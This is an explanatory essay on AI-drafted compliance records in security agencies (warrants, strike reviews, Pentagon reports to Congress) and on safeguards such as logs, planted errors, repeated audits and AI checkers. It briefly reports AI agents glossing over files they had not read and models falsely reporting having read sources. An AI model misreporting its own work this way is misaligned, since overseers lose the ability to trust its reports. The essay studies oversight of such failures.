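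But it would not have caught the best-known false statement in a recent American warrant. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor in her home during a raid. A detective had sworn that he had verified through a postal inspector that a suspect was receiving parcels at her address. Louisville's police later found that he had not contacted the inspector. The judge reportedly signed five warrants in 12 minutes, but reading more slowly would not have shown her that the statement was false, because someone had to call the postal inspector to find that out.

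### What carries over to secret agencies

Reviewers in security agencies probably hurry too. Utah's judges review search warrants during shifts in which they also handle bail, protective orders and arrest warrants, often late at night. They are independent of the police and know that a defence lawyer may one day read the application. If they still spend only three minutes on it, an agency official who works for the same commander as the person asking, with a longer queue and no defence lawyer to read the application later, is unlikely to be more careful just because the stakes are higher. Many more people review a FISA application than a Utah warrant, which should help, although the FBI audit showed that some of their signatures meant little.

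An opposing lawyer exposed the errors in Nevada County, but secret agencies mostly don't face one. State laws such as SB 524 also don't bind the CIA or the armed forces.

The police also have better evidence to check a draft against. The trooper was at the roadside and can correct a false sentence from memory, and the body camera may have recorded the stop, while a judge advocate reviewing a strike has only the documents in the folder. A model's false sentence should therefore be harder to catch in a strike review than in an arrest report, and the mistakes found in police reports are probably a poor guide to how many would go unnoticed in strike reviews.

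The Utah method could transfer quite well to security agencies. The researchers could time the judges because the software logged when each one opened a file. If classified systems keep similar logs, an inspector general could measure how long reviewers spend on a target folder or a search justification, and publish the median without revealing any targets.

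## Reports to legislatures and inspectors

Members of Congress rarely see a target folder or an FBI search justification. They learn much of what they know about the armed forces from reports they require by law, some of which the Pentagon now drafts with language models.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, estimated at a Washington think tank on 12 June 2026 that a model cuts the work on an annual report to Congress from 200 hours to five. In the transcript, Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), he described an official who can "load all the papers onto it" and get back a draft. He named no specific report and cited no measurements.

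Five hours is enough time to edit a draft but probably not to check it against its sources. At two minutes a page, an official would spend all five hours reading 150 pages of source material and have no time to read the draft. A report that used to take 200 hours presumably rests on more than 150 pages.

The interviewer asked Michael about hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) and about staff who let the model think for them. He replied that "there's risks in everything." He pointed to written policies and to an hour-long course that 50,000 people had taken, about one in thirty of the 1.5 million users he claimed. He also said he was talking about the average employee and not people fighting the war, but average employees write the reports to Congress.

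Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, had told a similar story in April. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), a team owed Congress a report but no longer had enough people to write it. Glassman told them to do the best they could with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, because he wasn't going to tell Congress there would be no report. A week later they told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years."

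They may have been right, since a short-staffed team could easily have been producing poor reports for years. But Glassman didn't identify the report, so outsiders can't compare it with earlier ones. A late or thin report would have shown Congress that the office had lost the people who did the work. Congress got a polished one instead, and the shortage became public only because Glassman mentioned it at a conference.

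Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* noted that it was unclear how the Pentagon checks the reports it writes for Congress with AI for accuracy. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, thought the quality of the work was still unproven. The Pentagon did not answer Rogelberg's request for comment.

### How many people use GenAI.mil

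The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon has since added ChatGPT and Grok. Within two months it had more than a million users, and five of the six military branches had adopted it, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Glassman said that staff were "pressurized to use it." CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, praised defence officials for showing how to "suppress institutional naysaying." That may be a good way to introduce software, but an agency that relies on people to catch bad drafts needs some who are willing to object.

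The later figures can't all be right unless the officials were counting different things. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. That same month the Pentagon announced that 1.6 million had ever used the platform. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quoted another official in September as saying that 1.7 million had used it and about 500,000 did so nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a still higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer.

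AI-drafted reports could disagree even on a fact as simple as how many people use a system. A report on GenAI.mil drafted from Michael's remarks would put daily use at 1.5 million, while one drafted from the September interview would put it at a third of that. Both would read equally well, so somebody would have to call the people who run the platform to find out which was right.

The September official also said that the department would extend the models to its secret and top-secret networks. Mistakes in reports written there will be harder to catch because so few people are allowed to read them. According to Ars Technica, the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a published report containing false, AI-generated case studies after an outside research group exposed the errors. An outside group could not check a classified annex this way because it would not have access to it.

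### The case for faster reports

Congress gave the Pentagon 1,429 new reporting requirements in fiscal year 2020, up from 513 in 2000. These are the Pentagon's own counts, published in *Defense Management* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. They cover only requirements added in each year and include briefings, though news stories often treat them as the number of reports due each year. Some requirements recur, so the full workload may be larger.

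If a model saved 195 hours on each of the 1,429, the Pentagon would free about 279,000 hours, or the working time of about 155 people. That estimate is probably too high, because few briefings take 200 hours to prepare. A smaller saving would still help offices that have lost staff. Federal News Network put the effort at "untold thousands of man-hours."

TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* attributes another argument to Michael, that the reports are repetitive and only a handful of people read them. The article also credits him with an instruction that Glassman gave his team, so he may not have made this argument either. The argument is fair whoever made it, because staff who spend five weeks on a report that nobody reads could be doing useful work instead.

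It is better to stop requiring a useless report than to automate it. A section of the House Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would repeal some reporting and briefing requirements. If the Pentagon automates a useless report, members will keep receiving it and may assume that someone in the department is still looking into the subject.

Delays also occur before drafting begins. GAO found that the Pentagon's legislative affairs office took three to six months to find the reporting requirements in new laws and assign them to the right offices. A model could search the laws much faster. Its mistakes would be fairly easy to catch, because the offices that write the reports already read the same laws to see which reports they will have to write.

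### What an agency learns by writing a report

The main objection to automating these reports is that preparing one makes an agency find out what it doesn't know. In GAO's inquiry, for example, auditors tried to find out how long each step of the reporting process took and learned that the Pentagon had little data on this. A summary of the Pentagon's files could not have supplied the answer. The finding also suggests that Michael's figure of 200 hours is a guess, unless the department has since started tracking this time.

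The objection is weaker when a report only compiles existing data. Congress might ask, for example, how many aircraft at each base were fit to fly last year. If the maintenance system holds the figures, a model can collect them and a reader can trace each one to its entry. Very little learning is lost, except where a base has entered nothing. A clerk would probably phone the base, while a model might gloss over the gap, as the agents in Smyth and colleagues' test often did with files they hadn't read.

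Other reports require a fresh judgment. GAO gives the example of air and missile defence on Guam, which Congress asked about in 2021. If the report must say whether the island's defences are good enough, last year's papers can supply only an old judgment. Somebody has to ask the commander what has changed, and may discover that two offices disagree. A model with only the papers would probably restate the old judgment in better prose, and the staff might well consider the result better than earlier reports.

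Many reports mix compiled facts with judgments. A report on a late weapons programme may include a table of missed dates, which a model can compile, and a sentence describing the remaining risk as moderate, which someone has to decide and defend. An official deciding how much to delegate could ask whether the report needs any answer that isn't already in the existing records.

Michael similarly separates "human drudgery", which AI should take over, from work that needs human judgment. But one of his examples of mundane wartime work was drafting the orders that staff send to their superiors for approval. Formatting such a request is drudgery, but choosing the reasons to put in it takes judgment because the commander will rely on them.

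### How inspectors test a file

An inspector can't redo the work behind a thousand files, so she usually reads a sample. Once all the documents are well written, she will learn little from reading them alone. If she checks each statement against its source, as the auditors of the FBI's wiretap applications did, the quality of the prose doesn't matter. This takes far longer, so she will review fewer files.

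Inspectors also look for anomalies. Many of the traditional ones are in the text, such as an empty box, an impossible date or a paragraph copied from another case. A model removes these from honest and dishonest files alike, but it can't alter records that the author doesn't control. If a file states that an analyst reviewed new imagery on Tuesday, the imagery system's log should show whether anyone opened an image that day. Software can make that comparison for every file, so looking for anomalies could become more effective than it was with paper records.

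Comparing reports from different offices works only if the offices wrote them separately. If seven commands describe a shared missile programme as on schedule and an eighth mentions cracked casings, the inspector will visit the eighth. But if all eight draft their accounts on GenAI.mil from the same background papers, the eighth may leave out the cracks, and eight matching accounts will be little better evidence than one. Comparing what people did is safer than comparing what they wrote, as the Utah researchers showed when they timed the judges.

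Interviews probably remain the most reliable source when AI writes the records. GAO interviewed officials from 11 parts of the Pentagon, partly about whether the legislative affairs office assigned reports to the right place. Officials from one part said the office got more than 90 per cent right, while those from three others said they typically contested between 10 and 50 per cent of their assignments. Officials generally settled these disputes by email and the tracking system recorded only the outcome, so a model summarising that system would have described an orderly process.

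Someone who did a check can often describe what was confusing about it, while someone who only signed a draft may know nothing beyond the text. But memory is also unreliable. An honest officer forgets a routine file within a year or two, and the pilots in the automation experiment recalled cues that had never appeared. Inspectors therefore need to question officers soon after they sign, which oversight bodies can seldom do.

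### The capacity of outside overseers

Even GAO, which has no reason to fear the Pentagon, depends on its cooperation. The Pentagon has 30 days to review some GAO drafts for sensitive or classified information before publication. In a sample of 39 reviews in 2024, GAO found that sensitivity reviews took 54 days on average and security reviews took 74. Faster drafting by auditors would not shorten that wait. AI might help the Pentagon's reviewers work faster, which would be more useful than saving time on writing the reports.

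The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, is much weaker. In 2023 it reported that agencies had not shown searches for Americans to be nearly as valuable as the Section 702 programme overall. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. *Security Without a Blank Check*, published in summer 2026 by ARI, an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement for those searches, describes the board as "gutted" and unable to issue new oversight reports.

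Trump also dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general that month, including the Pentagon's. Their offices continued to work, and the Justice Department's inspector general published the critical review of FBI searches later that year. But fewer inspectors may now be willing to fight an agency for access to its logs and staff, which they will need if the files stop being informative.

Congress is also short of technical expertise, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding the in-house technology office it lost in 1995. There is little sign that members have responded to the Pentagon's remarks about AI-written reports. The AI provisions that LawAI highlights in drafts of the 2027 defence bill concern autonomous weapons, procurement and adversaries. The 2026 act does require the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models. Officials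 could interpret this to include testing how often the models falsely report having read something.

Some foreign bodies have powers well suited to the problem. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency and the Dutch review committee for the intelligence services, the CTIVD, can all examine the material behind an agency's finished documents. It isn't clear whether any of them has examined AI-drafted records or uses language models in its own inspections. The MI5 case suggests they might start with standard assurances that officials repeat from one application to the next.

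Overseers could use models to catch this kind of repetition. A committee's staff could compare a new report with the previous ten and list every judgment that stayed the same while the dates changed. An unchanged sentence may still be true, but the staff would have something specific to ask about. They would need the old reports in digital form, and in 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon still delivered most of its reports on paper.

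Congress has had some trouble with AI-drafted bills. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) describes staff using Claude and ChatGPT to write legislation, and congressional lawyers who say that repairing these bills takes longer than drafting them would have. *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) credits the story to Politico and describes the House's drafting office as swamped. The congressional lawyers find the errors because checking the text of bills is their job. No comparable office checks the Pentagon's reports when they arrive, so the time the Pentagon saves by using AI may come with errors that nobody finds.

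## Ways to tie the record to the check

Language models have made convincing compliance records easy to write, and agencies can't reverse that. They can, however, ask for evidence that is still hard to produce without doing the check, such as an entry in a log that the officer doesn't control. They can also make the officer think before he reads the draft, or send someone else to repeat some of the checks. Almost nobody has tested these methods on AI-drafted records in a security agency, and the best evidence comes from hospitals, laboratories and online experiments.

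### Logs, source links and kept drafts

A log records who opened which document and when. If a strike review states that the lawyer looked at the newest image, the imagery system should show that his account opened it before he signed. This catches the most obvious kind of skipped check. It takes little extra work where the software already keeps such logs, though someone has to compare them with the files. The log also has to record people and models separately. Otherwise, if a model opens all 40 documents in a folder, the log will appear to show that the lawyer opened them, even if he opened none.

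Logs are better at showing that a check was skipped than that it was actually done. A missing entry is strong evidence that nobody looked, but a lawyer can open an image without examining it. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. Officers who know that inspectors count minutes could fake activity in a similar way.

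Linking each claim to its source addresses the problem of invented statements. A sentence about recent imagery, for example, has to link to an image, which a reader can open to check the date. But the linked source may not support the claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) examined four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences. Answers that seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. Current systems are probably much better, but an agency should measure this rather than assume it.

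Each claim in the record should link to the exact passage or image that supports it, in the original rather than a summary. Some claims, such as "none observed", have no single source. These could link to a list of the images reviewed and the hours they cover, which would also show the hours when nobody looked. Compiling the list takes time, and a hurried officer may attach whatever document is at hand instead.

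Keeping drafts, as California now requires for police reports, shows which words came from the model. A security agency should keep the prompts as well, because a lawyer who typed "is this attack lawful?" and one who typed "write a review concluding that this attack is lawful" may sign identical reviews.

Keeping prompts could also discourage good habits. A careful lawyer may ask for the strongest case for a strike and then the strongest case against it, and an investigator who saw only the first request would misjudge him. Staff who fear this may do their thinking in another tool and paste the result into the official one. Even a complete set of drafts can't show whether anyone looked at the building.

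### Judging before the draft appears

The judge advocate who filled in the form himself began to wonder about the time of day as he typed "none observed". Software can restore some of that reflection by hiding the model's draft until a judge advocate has written his own judgment. It might ask him whether the attack looks lawful, which fact he is least sure of and which image he relied on.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs of this kind, which they call cognitive forcing, on 199 people. Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to get it. These groups accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation.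 But participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

A later test with a language model was less encouraging. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people logic questions from the American law school entrance test and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures. Everyone answered alone first, then saw the model's advice and answered again. The researchers altered the advice in several ways, such as by adding a disclaimer or highlighting uncertain passages. These changes made people follow wrong advice less often, but generally did not make them better at judging when to follow it. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly deciding whether to rely on the model.

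An agency that adopts this safeguard should count the good drafts its officers reject as well as the bad ones they accept. If officers came to trust all drafts less, they would accept fewer bad ones but also reject more good ones.

The early judgment is also useful as evidence because it is timestamped and predates the draft. If a lawyer's first answer has matched the model's in all of his last 200 files, either the drafts are excellent or he is entering "lawful" just to move on to the next screen. At five minutes a file, the step takes five hours for 60 files, so a busy command might require it only where civilians live nearby.

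### A second checker or an appointed opponent

Having different people draft and check a record stops anyone from approving their own work, but Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. The checker needs a different task from the drafter. She could answer the form's questions from the folder without seeing the draft's answers, and software would then compare the two sets. If the draft describes the imagery as recent and she finds that it is five weeks old, the comparison shows the difference even if the draft reads well. This method also catches omissions, because her questions come from the form rather than the draft.

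The reason for hiding the first answer comes from a small experiment with fingerprint experts. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match some years before, but said it was a pair the FBI had famously matched by mistake. Only one of the five still called the prints a match.

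A blind second check roughly doubles the work. It becomes a formality if the two checkers swap answers or both run the folder through the same model.

One way to counter reasons written to fit a decision is to appoint someone to argue against the strike or wiretap. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to appoint outside lawyers for this since 2015, but it does so mainly on new or significant questions of law. Ordinary applications, where the Woods files went wrong, seldom get one. An assigned opponent may also be less effective than a sincere one. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a person who really disagreed led a group to more and better ideas than a person assigned to disagree.

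A model can write the opposing case in a minute, so a judge advocate may as well ask for one, but the file would then contain two fluent arguments about the same unchecked facts. A person assigned to argue the opposing case adds more if she can demand a newer image and hold the file until it arrives. An inspector could count how often she does this, and a count of zero would mean that the post adds no check in practice.

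### Warnings that block approval and limits on pace

Commanders reportedly approved the Minab targets despite warnings that the intelligence was old. A blocking warning would have stopped the software from accepting the approval until somebody cleared the warning.

Hospitals have long used both ordinary drug alerts and alerts that nearly block an order. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of ordinary alerts. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that nearly blocked orders for a dangerous combination of a blood thinner and an antibiotic. Doctors gave up the order after 57.2 per cent of these alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because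 the alert had delayed needed treatment for four patients.

Armies would face the same trade-off when a target is about to fire, so staff need some way to override the block. If the software accepts a written explanation, staff will have a model write it. The software could instead require either the catalogue number of a newer image or approval from a senior officer outside the unit, with the inspector general counting that officer's overrides each month. The block also has to be rare, because if it stopped two targets in five, officers would soon be clearing warnings as fast as the doctors did.

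Limits on approvals per hour address haste. American rules set a similar limit for laboratory workers who check cervical smears for cancer cells. They may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and their laboratory must have someone recheck at least 10 per cent of the cases they call negative.

If opening the sources behind a strike review takes 20 minutes, the equivalent limit is three reviews an hour for each lawyer. Ten lawyers on duty at all times could approve 720 targets a day. To strike 1,000, the commander would have to put four more lawyers on duty, prepare some reviews earlier or leave 280 targets for the next day. He would resist this limit, with good reason in some battles.

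A limit doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time it provides, since a lawyer can sign after one minute and wait out the other 19. A commander may also approve a whole list at once, so the limit would have to apply to the number of targets rather than the number of signatures.

### Planted errors

The most direct answer to automation bias is to plant faulty drafts in the queue and count how many the signers send back. The faults should include missing facts as well as false ones. The absurd sentences Axon plants in drafts are a crude version of this.

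Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects, as baggage screeners look for weapons. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7 per cent of the targets. When one image in a hundred did, they missed 30 per cent. Faults are similarly rare for a reviewer who reads drafts that are nearly always sound. If one draft in a hundred is faulty, adding four drafts with planted errors to each hundred raises the share to nearly 5 per cent. Reading a legal argument is a different skill from searching a picture, so the miss rates may not be the same.

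In the illustrative thousand cases, reviewers needed to catch nearly four in five of the false records. If a unit catches 40 of 50 planted faults, its true catch rate is probably between about 69 and 91 per cent. A test with 50 faults can therefore expose a bad unit, but certifying a good one requires more.

Somebody could act on a planted file, so the software must withdraw it before it reaches a pilot or a judge. This takes careful engineering and a willingness to accept some risk. If the planted faults are easy to recognise, such as a fake hospital with a misspelt name, staff will warn one another about them, and the catch rate will rise while real faults still get through.

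### Repeating a sample of checks

An officer may learn to satisfy any of these safeguards without doing the check. It is harder to game an audit in which the auditor repeats the check, because she goes back to the source and forms her own answer before she looks at the record.

Suppose a share *d* of an agency's records has no real check behind it, and that repetition always reveals this. A record drawn at random has a real check behind it with probability 1 − *d*. The chance that all *n* audited records do is (1 − *d*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of finding at least one bad record is

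P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

If *d* is 3 per cent, 29 audits will find at least one bad record about 59 per cent of the time. With 100 audits, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. The inspector general's auditors sampled 29 FBI applications, which was enough because the faults were widespread. A sample of that size would often miss a rarer problem.

Clean audits don't rule out problems. If 29 audits find none, the true share of cases with problems could still be almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 100 clean audits, it could be about 3 per cent.

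The formula changes if an audit reveals only a fraction *r* of the skipped checks it meets. *d* then becomes *rd*:

| Audits (*d* = 3%) | Audit reveals every skipped check | Audit reveals half | Audit reveals one in 50 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 29 | 59% | 35% | 2% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 6% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 99% | 16% |

The last column roughly describes an inspector who only reads the paperwork. If a model wrote the record of a skipped check as well as it writes any other, the page contains no sign of the skip, and *r* may be zero. The formula then gives zero however many files she audits, so she could read all 1,000 and find none of the 30 bad ones.

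Repetition doesn't always reveal a skipped check either. If the officer never looked at the new image and the building was still a warehouse, the auditor's answer will match the record. If only one skipped check in ten produced a wrong answer, an auditor who only compared answers would need about 1,000 audits instead of 100 for a 95 per cent chance of finding a skipped check. The best reason to combine repetition with logs is that logs can show that nobody opened the image even when the answer was right.

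Some facts also become impossible to establish later, such as who was in a building on a given day if the agency didn't keep the imagery. The audit therefore has to follow soon after the signature, and for some targets it should come before the strike. Careful people will disagree on a few files, so the agency needs to know how often two honest checks differ before it accuses anyone.

An agency could repeat one check in ten as an audit using about a third of the time that AI drafting saves. In the earlier incentive example, a check took six hours and a model cut the writing from two hours to 15 minutes. Over 1,000 records, that saves 1,750 hours, and repeating 100 of the checks would take 600. These audits would provide the 10 per cent chance of detection that the example required, as long as they caught every skipped check among those repeated.

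A computer should choose which records to audit, without warning and after the officer has signed them. The auditor should not report to the officer's commander. The audits would mean little if the auditor read the record first and agreed with it, or let a model repeat the check from the same folder.

### AI as a checker

Models are well suited to the tedious work of comparing statements with their sources, and there is good evidence that they can find faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI model trained to criticise computer code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

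Checking a compliance record is closer to the task in *MiniCheck* (2024), where Tang, Laban and Durrett tested whether models could tell if a document supports a sentence. GPT-4 and their own far cheaper model each scored about 75 per cent, averaging accuracy on supported sentences with accuracy on unsupported ones. Those models are now old, and the best current ones should do considerably better.

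Even a checker with the old score would be useful. The FBI applications in the first part of the audit had about 190 factual statements each. At the FBI's own error rate of 2.4 per cent, four or five of those would be wrong. A checker that catches three-quarters of the wrong statements and mistakenly flags a quarter of the right ones would flag about 50. At two minutes each, the supervisor would need an hour and 40 minutes to review them, instead of more than six hours for all 190. If the checker caught 90 per cent of the wrong statements and mistakenly flagged 5 per cent of the right ones, he would have about 13 to review, which would take under half an hour. He should still sample a few that the checker passed.

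Contradictions are the easiest faults for a model to find because both conflicting statements are in the file. Unsupported claims take more work because the model has to search everything to establish that there is no evidence for them. The supervisor can rely on a finding of no evidence only if a log shows that the model opened every file.

An agency can test its checking model with the same planted errors it uses to test people, and should repeat the test whenever the model changes. The model's flags need to go to someone with the authority to change the whole file, which worked best in the experiments on AI teams. A list of the statements the model could not confirm would show readers what to check, but a "verified by AI" mark on the cover would do harm because readers would treat it as one more approval.

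### Presidential and Pentagon rules

Current American rules mostly govern the software rather than individual records. The best known is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires people who authorise or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and the weapons must pass a second review before troops receive them. Breaking Defense noted that the deputy secretary can waive one or both reviews for urgent military need. Legislative text from the U.S. Congress would give the defence secretary 30 days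 to tell the defence committees about a waiver and explain it.

The reviews are real checks, but they examine a weapon's design once, not the facts behind each strike. A program that drafts legal reviews probably falls outside them, because a person still selects the target and another system carries the bomb. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software chain leading to a strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, reviewers could examine more of the targeting software. They could test whether a drafting tool invents statements about imagery, but not whether a particular lawyer opened the folder on a particular night.

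The framework for AI in national security that the Biden administration issued in October 2024, alongside National Security Memorandum 25, came closer to addressing the problem. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people, and from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. The first rule required a check, at least of the tool, but the second required only a label, from which a commander would have learned as little about the facts as the court in Arizona learned from the trooper's disclosure.

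The framework has almost certainly lapsed. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 doesn't name the framework, but the framework was guidance associated with the Biden memorandum. NSPM-11 also called for a replacement policy on AI in national security systems and an update of Directive 3000.09, both within 90 days, by 3 September. Neither appears to be public as of early December 2026, and some of the rules will be in a classified annex.

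Observers disagree about the new memorandum. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accused it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) considered it more careful than the administration's earlier AI policy because it requires testing and forbids unlawful surveillance. Both descriptions fit, since the memorandum orders agencies to develop standard testing methods and train their staff, but also to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

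The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for protecting civil liberties and privacy, but it doesn't require anyone to check the facts behind a particular search. Another clause, written with companies such as Anthropic in mind, may be more useful for compliance records. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency that enforced it would have a better idea which version of a model had drafted a given file, and could review the affected records when a version proved unreliable.

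A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the rapid update. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new directive shortened testing or curtailed "human judgement over the use of force".

### Bills in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a fuller set of rules in June as part of its defence bill for 2027. The rules largely follow a proposal by two Democratic senators, Coons and Reed. In their summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), they accept that the military needs to adopt AI quickly and argue that "speed must be matched with care". The Republican majority put the text into the bill, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

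A proposed requirement that systems keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of a target comes close to the safeguards above. How much it would achieve depends on what counts as "logic". If it means a log of the sources the software used and the scores it gave them, an inspector could compare that log with the signed file. If a written explanation is enough, a language model can write one afterwards that may not describe what led to the choice.

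The bill would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses could be the most valuable entries, because a reviewer who catches an invented statement shows the next reviewer what to look for. But staff have to report them, and an officer who admits that he almost signed a false record takes a risk. Rocco adds in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the draft requires the Pentagon to review and verify different AI models and assess their effects on privacy.

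The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to establish that the systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. That would be a check, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request cut the office's funding by two-thirds. With a third of its money and more systems to test, the office would be under pressure to rely on the makers' paperwork. Another section, from a Democrat and a Republican, would have the Pentagon assess whether AI use erodes essential military skills. If that study covered reading raw intelligence, it would show how long officers would remain able to check the drafts.

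Much of the bill depends on a vaguer phrase. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would prohibit lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Directive 3000.09 already uses the phrase but has never clearly defined it. A critic of a related bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined was a loophole that could make the law meaningless. Michael Klare replied in the same article that the exceptions in Slotkin's bill were strict and would require a credible explanation from senior officials. He conceded that the Pentagon would find a way around Congress if it was determined to.

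Both have a point, but requiring a credible explanation is no longer much of an obstacle when a model can draft one. The same applies to Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, which Gizmodo describes as requiring a high-ranking official's approval for "high-consequence actions". Approval by a senior official is a stronger check than approval by a junior one only if the senior official has time to examine the evidence, and senior officials usually have less time.

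None of this was law by early December. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, the full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee. The committee version of the House bill directed the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but left most of the details to the department. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) compared the senators' proposals and concluded that important gaps in civilian protection would remain.

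### The EU exclusion and Human Rights Watch's proposals

The European Union's AI Act contains several rules that would suit compliance records. For systems it classes as high-risk, it requires automatic logs and requires makers to help human overseers stay aware of what it calls automation bias. But it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them.

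If a police force used the same software for ordinary crime, the Act would apply, although a tool that merely drafts reports may not count as high-risk. If an intelligence service used it only for national security, the service would be subject only to its own country's law. This exclusion is usually defended on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The member states therefore still have to decide whether their own inspectors can see the logs.

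Human Rights Watch wants governments to go much further. In a briefing for United Nations talks in June 2026, it called for an immediate moratorium on basing target selection on any kind of AI. The moratorium would last until states had put several conditions in place, including traceable systems and deliberate, informed decisions by people. A strict moratorium would end machine-made target lists, but it might not apply to a lawyer who uses a model to write up a target that people chose. It would also stop a commander from using software that detects a school on a public map.

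Two of the organisation's other ideas relate more directly to the check. It says that the speed and scale of military systems must stay within the "cognitive capacities of users", which is the principle behind a limit on approvals per hour. It proposes no number, so an army could accept the principle without slowing down. It also argues that a military that chooses a faster method of attack can't then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. A court that accepted this argument would ask how many minutes the commander had allowed for each target, and he couldn't answer that by producing a well-written file.

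The briefing also recommends that states develop common practices for auditing and for review after an attack. It doesn't specify whether the auditors should repeat the checks or read the records. A state could meet the recommendation with a yearly report written by a model.
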